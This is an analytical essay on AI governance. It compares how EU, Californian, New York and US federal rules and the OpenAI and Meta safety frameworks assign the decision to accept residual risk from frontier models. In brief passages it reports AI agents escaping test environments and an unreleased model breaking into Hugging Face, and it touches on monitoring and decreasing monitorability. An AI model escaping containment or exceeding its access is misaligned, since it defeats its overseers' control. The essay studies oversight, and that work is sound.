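The Code does assume that someone approves a company's reports and its safety framework (its policy for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to proceed). The glossary defines either document as "confirmed" once it has received the "required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". The company sets those procedures, so they may require the chief executive's signature or only a team lead's.

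The AI Office could argue for a stricter reading. Under the recitals, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk and companies should interpret the Code in light of its purpose, and a junior manager's approval of a model that could help build a biological weapon fits badly with both. But the recital on proportionality gives detail in documentation and reporting as its example, not seniority, and the drafters could easily have added a seniority rule if they had wanted one.

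### What the Code can enforce

The Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for companies to demonstrate compliance. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

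The regulator focuses enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, so they can be more certain about what it will check. But following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

The only signature rule that comes with the Code concerns the form for joining it, which the European Commission wants signed by somebody with enough authority to bind the company, "e.g. a senior executive". That signature commits the company to managing its risks, but the Code does not require anyone of similar seniority to sign when the company accepts a risk.

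Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers apply to new models first and will extend in 2027 to models that were already on the market when the obligations began in August 2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

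The AI Office began with formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, dates the first ones to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, on the legal site Mondaq, gives 29 August. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model.

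In early November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. This is a problem for any acceptance decision, because a company can't weigh a risk it hasn't noticed.

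The Commission also wants to know how the two companies have changed their risk assessments since the incidents, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. This matters for acceptance because a serious incident can undermine the justification in a Model Report. But the questions officials have described concern testing, monitoring and incidents, not who approved a release.

Uuk also describes an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to verify what companies tell it, since the most demanding obligations rest on the companies' own declarations. The same criticism applies to Commitment 4, under which a company chooses its criteria, its margin and its decision-maker, and then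 declares the result acceptable. The AI Office can challenge any of these, but only if its staff understand the evidence well enough to disagree.

### California requires disclosure

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is mainly a transparency law. Its central term, "catastrophic risk", means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

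SB 53's threshold is high. MIL-STD-882E calls a mishap Catastrophic if it kills one person or costs $10 million, a hundredth of SB 53's dollar figure. A cyberattack that killed ten hospital patients and injured nobody else would fall short of SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries. Twenty such attacks would kill 200 people, but each would still fall short because SB 53 counts harm by the incident. The law therefore has the same weakness as a hazard list whose risks are never added together.

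Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before making a new frontier model available to others, sending risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents. Some apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The safety framework must explain how the developer sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces the risks it finds, and reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. So the law assumes the developer makes this decision, but it doesn't require the developer to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, or to stop if it is not.

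According to Latham & Watkins, the report on each new model covers the model's capabilities and intended uses, the results of risk assessments, outside evaluations and safeguards. A developer can disclose all of these accurately without explaining why it thought the remaining risk was worth taking, so the report does not replace written reasons.

The law lets a developer decide how senior the person accepting the risk must be, but requires it to disclose the arrangement. The published framework must document governance structures, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and the developer may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. A developer that let its head of product make every release decision would meet this requirement if it described the arrangement honestly in its framework.

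California lets outsiders read more than the EU does. Anyone can download a developer's framework and reports and compare what it promised with what it later disclosed. Assessments of risks from internal use are less visible because, according to CalMatters, the developer only has to send the state a summary of them.

### New York follows, and Illinois adds audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amended one that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers must publish safety frameworks that explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Davis Polk. The answers to the three questions are therefore much the same as in California. The company has to explain its approach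 but chooses who makes the decision.

The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even the higher penalty is small for developers subject to the stricter duties, which apply above $500 million in revenue. It is less than 0.6% of their revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

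New York differs more in how it will supervise companies. A new state office will have the authority to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office could perhaps require more detail about who approves a release, though a rule setting the approver's rank would go well beyond the disclosure the Act is based on.

The final version of the RAISE Act leaves out the third-party audits that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Illinois's SB 315 does provide for independent audits, starting in 2028. An auditor who sees the internal records could check whether the right person approved a model, which readers of a published framework can't do. But she can check this only if the company's framework specifies who may accept a given risk.

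### The White House accord assumes that companies fix everything

At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord includes Meta, which has not signed the EU Code.

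The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord also requires the board committee to "ensure any issues identified are remediated" (text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*), and it gives the internal team a similar task. Taken literally, this leaves no residual risk to accept, because the company fixes every problem that anyone finds. But if a filter stops 99.5% of harmful requests and nobody knows how to stop the rest, somebody has to decide whether to release the model anyway, and the accord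 doesn't mention that decision.

The accord gives the board committee only an oversight role. Its members receive reports and see that problems get fixed, but the accord doesn't require their agreement before a launch. A company could still give the committee the acceptance decision, which would be sensible because its members are senior and don't run the product.

The outside auditor could strengthen the committee by telling it things that managers would rather not. How much the auditor helps depends on whom the company hires and what it lets her test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together. The accord's signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

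### Severity changes the safeguards but not the signatory

| | Explicit decision that the risk is acceptable? | Written reasons? | Decision-maker of a stated rank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, before proceeding | Yes, to the AI Office | No |
| California (SB 53) | No, but the developer must explain how it reviews risk when deciding to deploy | No, only the results of assessments | No |
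| New York (RAISE Act) | No, broadly as in California | No, broadly as in California | No |
| White House accord | No | No | No, although a board committee oversees the controls |

None of these four instruments ties the signatory's rank to the severity of the risk, so the same executive could accept the smallest risk and the largest. The audits in Illinois would not create such a link by themselves. Severity does affect other requirements. Under the EU Code, a more dangerous model needs stronger safeguards, and in California and New York, the size of the possible harm determines which risks a company must cover in its framework.

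A company can set its own rule about who must accept which risks, and the law would then give that rule some force, because both the EU Code and SB 53 require developers to implement the frameworks they write. If a framework required the chief executive to accept the most serious risks, with the board's agreement, then a release approved only by the head of product would breach the framework and could lead to a penalty. However, this gives developers an incentive not to specify who must sign, since a framework that says only that "leadership" decides is almost impossible to breach.

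## Who accepts residual risk under frontier developers' frameworks

Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a designee accepts the risk that remains after safeguards. Meta's framework gives the decision to the Chief AI Officer, although one passage would let a subordinate make it alone. Neither company's rules on who decides require a more senior person when the risk is more severe.

These two developers' rules don't show how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI or NVIDIA assign the same decision. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists accountability and periodic updating among the features that developers' policies share, but notes that each policy takes its own approach. Accountability there means internal and external oversight that encourages a company to follow its policy, and a company can have such oversight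 without naming anyone who accepts the risk.

### How a decision reaches OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) is the company's main safety policy. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). The policy covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says its other safety work deals with many smaller harms.

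Each kind of capability has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it could create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. Both thresholds apply to the model before safeguards are added.

A release then goes through five steps:

1. Staff test the model and write a Capabilities Report.
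2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has reached a threshold.
3. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report. This sets out how the harm could happen, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of release.
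5. OpenAI Leadership makes the final decision.

Appendix B of the framework defines Leadership as the chief executive "or a person designated by them" and makes Leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". This is clearer than the EU Code, which allocates four responsibilities for risk without mentioning acceptance. Leadership is also responsible for paying for safeguards, so the person who accepts the risk can do something about it.

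Those safeguards can require a lot of extra computing. In August 2026, OpenAI made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring checks every token (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds roughly 20% to the computing required.

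The word "any" in Appendix B also means that the authority has no upper limit. The same person may accept a trivial risk or one that could kill thousands of people, provided OpenAI considers the more severe risk sufficiently minimised.

#### The designee

Appendix B sets no minimum rank for the designee and reserves no class of risk for the chief executive. The chief executive could therefore designate the head of product for every release, including releases of models that had reached Critical. By contrast, NIST's guide for federal computer systems forbids an authorising official to delegate acceptance.

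Some delegation is sensible. OpenAI releases models often, and a chief executive who reviewed every minor update would have less time for the dangerous ones. But one more sentence in the framework could have created two tiers of authority, by allowing delegation below a stated level of risk and forbidding it above. No rule now requires the chief executive to keep the most serious decisions, though they may well do so.

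#### An advisory group that cannot block

The Safety Advisory Group has more influence over how OpenAI classifies a model than over whether it releases one. The group decides whether the framework covers a model in doubtful cases, and whether a model has reached a threshold. The product team does neither, which gives some protection against the convenient ratings that worried investigators of the F-35.

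At the last step, however, the group only advises. OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations or decide without its participation, and OpenAI states that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A refusal by the group leaves the decision with leadership, whereas under NASA's rules a technical authority's refusal sends the decision up a level.

The filibuster clause lets Leadership act without the group's recommendation, whether to restrict a model or to release one. This is reasonable for restrictions. If a released model were helping someone make a weapon, the chief executive should be able to switch it off without waiting for a committee. A narrower clause could let Leadership act alone only to restrict a model and require the group's recommendation before any release. That requirement need not cause a long delay, because the framework already has a fast track for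 urgent cases.

The group's independence is limited too. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Members who repeatedly object to launches may worry that they won't be reappointed. Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is reasonable when choosing between two equally good safeguards, but it also means the group has to consider the effect on the launch.

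#### A board that may reverse

OpenAI's board has the strongest check. Its Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

Unlike concurrence, a power to reverse can be used only after the decision has been made. Under Appendix B, a release can go ahead before any director has looked at it, and the directors must then notice a problem and act. If OpenAI runs the model on its own computers, the board can have it switched off, which prevents further harm but does not undo an attack that has already happened. If OpenAI has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people have copies and the board can't recall them.

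Directors are also more likely to question a decision if they know it was contested, but the framework doesn't require Leadership to tell the board when it has overruled the Safety Advisory Group. Employees have a partial remedy, since they can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, compare it with what the company did, and raise concerns about a possible violation. However, overruling the group isn't a violation, so an employee who discovered it might have nothing to report.

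#### What OpenAI writes down

The framework requires OpenAI to document the reports sent to the group, and the group's decision and reasoning. For major releases, the company also publishes the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for the decision, with redactions where necessary. These documents cover much of what an acceptance record needs, including the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk.

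The framework's main omission is a rule requiring an internal record of the last step, the acceptance itself, signed by the chief executive or designee. The framework does ask for the advisers' reasoning, which may also explain Leadership's decision if Leadership follows their advice, but if Leadership rejects the advice, that reasoning supports the opposite decision.

An acceptance can also last a long time. OpenAI requires fresh treatment of a new model only if the model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address, and it expects most releases to reuse earlier safeguards. This avoids repetition, but the attackers, the users and the number of models in service can all change while the report stays the same. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards on "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working, but Appendix B sets no end date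 for acceptances.

### What OpenAI added in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's approach to the laws of California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May 2026, the company described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The two documents therefore operate together but cover different harms.

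| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Thousands, including grave injuries | More than 50 in one incident |
| Economic damage | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $1 billion in one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

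The newer document would cover a cyberattack that killed 200 hospital patients, which falls below the older document's threshold for severe harm. This difference doesn't change who signs, as it might in a system of authority tiers, because the newer document refers readers to Appendix B for how OpenAI governs deployment. The natural reading is that the chief executive or a designee accepts these smaller risks too.

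The newer document has a section called "Systemic risk acceptance determination". In deciding whether to accept a residual risk, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm and whether the safeguards are strong enough. As a safety margin, it may treat a model as having reached a threshold if it cannot rule that out. Missing evidence can send the decision to a more senior official under the military's rule for unfinished software work, whereas at OpenAI it leads to stronger safeguards and the same person decides.

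Under OpenAI's framework, a model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is within acceptable levels, but that sentence doesn't name the approver. OpenAI does document why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning, two of the most useful entries in any acceptance record. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts inform the justification "as available and appropriate", so an outside opinion is optional.

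The document also has the board of directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company's provider for the EU, oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework does not expressly give the Irish directors the power to reverse a release decision. They could presumably refuse to offer a model in Europe, but that seems unlikely once the parent company's chief executive has accepted the risk.

#### Decisions before release

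Since the summer, OpenAI has moved some safety decisions earlier in a model's life. The November post on managing frontier risk divides that life into three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to others. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. The US military similarly accepts the risk of testing a system separately from the risk of putting it into service. Separate decisions make sense for AI because a model can do damage before any customer has used it. During testing in July, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

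The post does not name the reviewer. It says the company's determinations "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the Preparedness Framework the group reviews every covered deployment. Perhaps the post says "may" only because many internal steps fall outside the framework. If "may" also applies to covered releases, the group's role has become weaker without an amendment to Appendix B. OpenAI could remove the doubt by naming the reviewer for each stage and saying when the group must take part.

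Training itself may soon require a decision about whether to accept residual risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. The company was still working on a framework to codify this practice, so outsiders can't yet tell who would read the safety case and decide whether the run should continue.

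According to Constantin, OpenAI also promised on 18 August to replace the Preparedness Framework because the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version, so Version 2 still seems to be the best statement of who accepts risk at the company.

### One officer or two at Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of the policy formerly called the Frontier AI Framework. It covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. For each, it lists catastrophic outcomes and "threat scenarios", which describe how a model could help cause them. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk run the process, and the Director reports to the Chief AI Officer.

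The framework describes their powers differently in three places.

| Section | Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.2 | Which risk threshold the model has reached before safeguards | The Chief AI Officer **and** the Director |
| 2.1.3 | Whether to release the model, test it further or add safeguards | The Chief AI Officer **or** the Director |
| 2.3 | Release, as part of the Director's overall responsibilities | The Director carries out the process, "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer" |

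Section 2.1.3 would let the Director approve a release alone, but section 2.3 would also require the Chief AI Officer's approval. The passages are consistent if the Director makes the decision and the Chief AI Officer then approves it, but that reading makes the "or" nearly redundant. Alternatively, section 2.3 may state the general rule and section 2.1.3 may let the Chief AI Officer delegate. The cautious reading is that the Chief AI Officer must approve every release, since that satisfies all three passages.

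This kind of ambiguity matters when something goes wrong. Suppose Meta releases a model with only the Director's name on the approval, and the model later helps criminals shut down a bank. Whether an auditor found that Meta had followed its own framework would depend on which section the auditor applied. The Chief AI Officer could cite section 2.1.3, and the Director could cite section 2.3.

Even on the stricter reading, two names would not amount to independent concurrence, because the Director works for the Chief AI Officer and depends on that officer for staff, money and computing power. The framework does require the Chief AI Officer to provide enough of all three for state-of-the-art risk assessment, which is useful, but a Director who withholds agreement is still disagreeing with their boss. The US military avoids this problem by requiring its user representative to be a peer of the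 person accepting the risk.

#### Who advises and who checks

Before a release, the research and product teams review the residual risk assessment, and a multidisciplinary team of reviewers joins them "as needed". The framework does not define when that is. The research and product teams know the model best, but they also most want to release it. If no other reviewers join them, only the Director has a specific duty to be sceptical.

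Meta also runs a company-wide review before each launch to check that teams have put their safeguards in place. Such a check would have helped JPMorgan's model reviewers. An internal governance function periodically reviews risk practices, and the board of directors oversees product and regulatory compliance. The section on accountability does not expressly authorize either to reverse a release. A board can usually overrule an executive even without a written power to do so, but OpenAI's explicit wording makes it easier for a director to raise the matter.

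Meta's employees can report breaches of the framework confidentially or anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. All reports ultimately go to the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director. This is awkward if an employee thinks the two officers accepted a risk they should have refused, because two of the three recipients would be the subjects of the complaint.

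#### Exposure before the full decision

Meta sometimes tries a model on a limited percentage of users, a "controlled deployment" under its framework, before releasing it widely. If the model is reasonably likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than earlier ones, Meta first carries out a preliminary assessment. If that reveals materially higher risk, Meta must add sufficient safeguards before proceeding. Meta publishes the full preparedness report, which contains the risk assessment and the reasons for release, with the wider launch.

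A small trial can be a good way to learn about a model, and banks use caps for the same purpose. But it limits some harms better than others. If a model gives bad medical advice and 1% of users can try it, about 1% of the possible victims are exposed. A trial with a million people may expose everyone if the danger is that one skilled user designs a pathogen. The framework should therefore state who accepts the risk of the trial itself. The closest it comes is section 2.1.3, which covers approval "for deployment".

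### The frameworks compared

| | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Meta: Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version or date | Version 2, April 2025 | May 2026 | Version 2 |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts where appropriate | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed |
| Who accepts | Chief executive or designee | Refers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework | Chief AI Officer; one passage allows the Director of Alignment and Risk instead |
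| Who may overrule | The board may reverse | As under Appendix B; the Irish subsidiary's board also oversees risk for EU purposes | The board has oversight, with no express power to reverse |
| Does the signatory change with severity? | No | No | No |
| Is there an acceptance limit? | Only in general terms: risk must be "sufficiently" minimised | Only in general terms: risk must be within "acceptable levels" | Yes: "moderate or lower" |

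### Tiers and limits do different work

Meta's last entry in the table shows that a developer can grade risk by severity without authority tiers. Its framework has three risk thresholds. A model is *moderate or lower* if it could not substantially contribute to any of the threat scenarios, and *high* if releasing it could. It is *critical* if merely continuing to develop it could, or if it would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta could not reduce that risk in the planned release.

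These thresholds describe the model before safeguards, but Meta also applies the lowest one after them. It may release a high or critical model only if it has defined, put in place and validated enough safeguards to bring the risk down to that of a moderate or lower model. This is an acceptance limit, because the framework gives nobody the authority to release a model that exceeds it.

Suppose a second developer used the same three levels with military-style tiers.

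| Risk after safeguards | Under Meta's limit | Under hypothetical tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Chief AI Officer or Director may accept | Head of product may accept |
| High | Nobody may accept | Chief executive may accept |
| Critical | Nobody may accept | Chief executive may accept, if the board concurs |

The limit is stricter than the tiers for the two upper levels. A chief executive with a persuasive case could release a high-risk model under the tiers, but the limit would forbid it. The US military's rules set no acceptance limit, so they resemble the third column.

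Meta's framework makes no further distinctions among models below the limit. A model that could barely help an attacker and one that experts narrowly judge to fall short of a substantial contribution both count as moderate or lower risk, and the same officers approve both. The second decision is much harder and deserves a more senior or more independent review, but the framework does not call for one.

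A limit also gives a manager a stronger reason to argue for a lower rating than tiers do, because an unwelcome rating stops the launch instead of requiring a more senior signature. In the specimen record for the invented model Heron 5, the estimated chance of an attack on a hospital was 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 25 at the most pessimistic. If the company's limit were 1 in 100, the choice between those figures would decide whether it could release the model.

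Meta's limit is qualitative, which leaves even more room for argument. The company usually judges residual risk by having experts consider how far the model, with its safeguards, would contribute to a threat scenario. Reasonable experts could disagree about whether cutting a criminal's costs by a third is "substantial". The officers who approve the release also determine the result, and they helped assign the threshold at the start. A limit would constrain releases better if someone outside that chain decided whether a model exceeded it.

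Meta sets a separate limit on development, which it words in two ways. Its table of thresholds allows work on a critical model to continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The explanation that follows requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The second version is stricter, because "acceptable" could mean whatever the Chief AI Officer is prepared to accept.

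#### Why OpenAI's limit is harder to find

OpenAI's documents also appear to limit which models it will release. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not release a model that has reached High until the company has sufficiently minimised the risk. Under the newer document, it does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards bring the risk down.

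But neither document defines "sufficiently" or "acceptable" as an amount of residual risk. The tiers in the newer document are levels of capability, so they don't show how much risk may remain once safeguards are in place.

Suppose the Safety Advisory Group finds that a model's safeguards do not sufficiently minimise the risk, but the chief executive wants to release it. The framework can be read as forbidding the release, because it requires sufficient safeguards and the group's job is to assess them. It can also be read as letting the chief executive reject the group's finding, decide that the safeguards are sufficient and accept the remaining risk. Appendix B favours the second reading, because it gives Leadership all final decisions. Even on that reading, the chief executive may not release a model whose risk they judge unacceptable.

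The closest thing to a firm stop is the rule that OpenAI must halt further development of Critical models until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Because the rule depends on capability, nobody can avoid it by pointing to a model's existing safeguards. But the halt ends when OpenAI writes the standard, and OpenAI decides what the standard contains.

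### Who may move the line

A company whose framework forbids it from accepting a risk can still accept that risk by amending the framework. If a release is forbidden on Monday and permitted on Friday because someone rewrote a definition, the company accepted the risk when it made the change, though the person who approves the release can truthfully say that it met every requirement. Under NASA's current directive, relaxing a requirement that affects safety counts as a risk acceptance and needs the same signatures.

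Companies have good reason to amend their frameworks, because AI changes quickly and a company that never revised its framework would soon be testing for the wrong dangers. But an amendment can raise the accepted risk for every later model, while an ordinary acceptance covers one release. One would therefore expect an amendment to need at least as senior a signature, with a statement of how much risk it adds.

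#### The rules for amendment

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the standard process. The chief executive or a designee therefore makes the final decision, and the framework constrains that same person. The board can reverse decisions, presumably including those on amendments.

OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework has a more elaborate procedure for updates. The advisory group, the head of preparedness, the general counsel and several other senior people may propose them, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material updates to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish board "for oversight", and publishes the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. The procedure does not name a final approver or list the two boards' agreement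 as a condition. Because of the 30-day window, a company could relax a rule and release a model under the relaxed version before announcing the change.

Meta reviews its framework at least once a year, and the Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for updates. Meta may remove an outcome from its list of catastrophic outcomes if it no longer meets four criteria: it must be plausible, catastrophic, newly made possible by AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Published criteria make an arbitrary deletion harder to defend. But they are demanding, and a harm that unfolds slowly could fail the last criterion no matter how many people it killed. Meta says it handles such harms through other processes.

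#### Taking a risk off the list

Amending a framework can remove the need for a formal acceptance of risk. In the second version of its framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the danger that models might manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale. It reasoned that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions at the level of society. It still banned using its products to manipulate political views and continued to investigate misuse.

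Those are serious reasons, and the list may be more useful because it is shorter. But from then on, the Preparedness Framework did not require anyone to assess or accept whatever risk of mass persuasion remained in a new model.

The risk returned a year later under another name, harmful manipulation. The EU Code requires companies to consider it, so the Frontier Governance Framework includes it. OpenAI sets no levels for it there and describes its approach as exploratory. The company thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. If so, whoever approves a release has to accept this risk with little evidence about its size.

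#### Reaching a level before writing the rules for it

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no models with Critical capabilities and expected to update its framework again before it had one. On 1 September 2026, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had announced a rewrite of the framework two weeks earlier, and it described the safeguards for Astra in a separate post.

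OpenAI may have kept to the framework's text, because an expectation isn't a promise and the framework requires OpenAI to specify Critical safeguards, but not in any particular place. Even so, whoever approved those safeguards decided how much protection a Critical model needs, and so how much risk the company would tolerate from all such models. That was a larger decision than whether to release any one of them, and the obvious way to make it was the framework's amendment procedure, which includes a recommendation from the advisory group on the change itself.

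The same flexibility can make a company safer. The monitoring that now requires a fifth more computing at OpenAI became mandatory without waiting for the rewritten framework. A developer should not have to finish a long procedure before adding a safeguard. A sensible rule would let managers tighten requirements immediately but have them refer any proposal to loosen them to the board.

#### When a rival lowers its standards

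The most explicit permission to move the line is OpenAI's clause on marginal risk, which means the risk a model adds to what already exists. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must then meet three conditions:

- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
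- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards have drawbacks and prevent little harm if attackers can go elsewhere. A filter that blocks criminals also blocks some hospital staff trying to find flaws in their own network. If the criminals already have an unfiltered model from another company, the filter may mostly hurt the hospital.

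Some invented numbers show the weakness. Suppose a rival's unprotected model leads to 0.50 expected major cyberattacks a year. Five other developers each add 0.01, so the total is:

0.50 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.55 attacks per year

One of the five relaxes its safeguards, and its own contribution rises to 0.03. The total goes up to 0.57, an increase of less than 4%, which the company might reasonably call not meaningful. The other four make the same calculation and do the same:

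0.50 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.65 attacks per year

Each of the five has now tripled its contribution, and the total has risen by 18%. All five are still far more protective than the rival. The clause, like the military's hazard lists, has no rule for the total.

OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, which is a strength of its framework. Other companies, regulators and journalists would at least know that the requirements had changed, which they might never learn from an ordinary acceptance. But the clause names only "we" as the assessor of whether the overall risk has increased, so Appendix B presumably applies and the chief executive or a designee decides. That person is competing with the company whose conduct triggers the clause and has the most to gain from matching that conduct.

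#### Many small changes

A line can also stay where it is while the model moves towards it. Under Meta's framework, a modified model inherits the original's risk threshold if the modification is "non-material", even when it increases the model's abilities in a dangerous area. At least equivalent safeguards must stay in place. Suppose each of ten updates improves a model's success at finding software flaws by 3%. Nobody is likely to call any one of them material, but together they give:

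1.03^10 ≈ 1.34

The model is now about a third better at the task than the one whose risk the officers accepted. Meta's rule on modifications doesn't specify who decides whether a change is material or require anyone to compare the latest version with the original. Its broader duty to update a report applies when circumstances materially alter the earlier assessment, so it also depends on what counts as material. Comparing every update with the version the Chief AI Officer approved, rather than with last month's, would close most of this gap with little extra work.

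## What published release documents show about acceptance

Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a designee may accept residual risk of any severity. In September 2026, OpenAI launched one model that had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and two that had not. Its release documents may therefore show whether someone more senior accepted the risk of the more dangerous model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers all three models. A system card is a report on a model's tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model.

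Readers cannot tell from published documents who signed. The card's account of the safeguards is a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI may keep a signed acceptance, a list of objections and an expiry date in unpublished files. A missing field therefore shows only that OpenAI did not disclose the information. The comparison also does not cover Claude Opus 5.5, Meta's Muse models or Google's Gemini models.

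### The same sentence for three launches

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 22 September it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that reach only the High threshold for cybersecurity. A week later it launched dots, agents that run on Astra around the clock, each with its own cloud computer and access to tools such as email. The table's entries for Astra come from OpenAI's two September posts about the model and from the card's chapters on safeguards and monitorability (how well monitors can detect a model's misbehaviour). The other entries come from the card's appendices.

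| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability threshold | Critical | High | Critical |
| Residual risk | Test results, but no overall estimate; "monitorability has decreased" | Test results, but no overall estimate | "Known vulnerabilities", but no overall estimate |
| Reason for accepting it | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm"; better alignment than the previous model | Same capability levels as the previous models, so "the same set of safeguards" | Attacks "typically needed significant setup" |
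| What would reopen the decision | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dissent | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who decided | "OpenAI leadership", after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | Same wording | Same wording |

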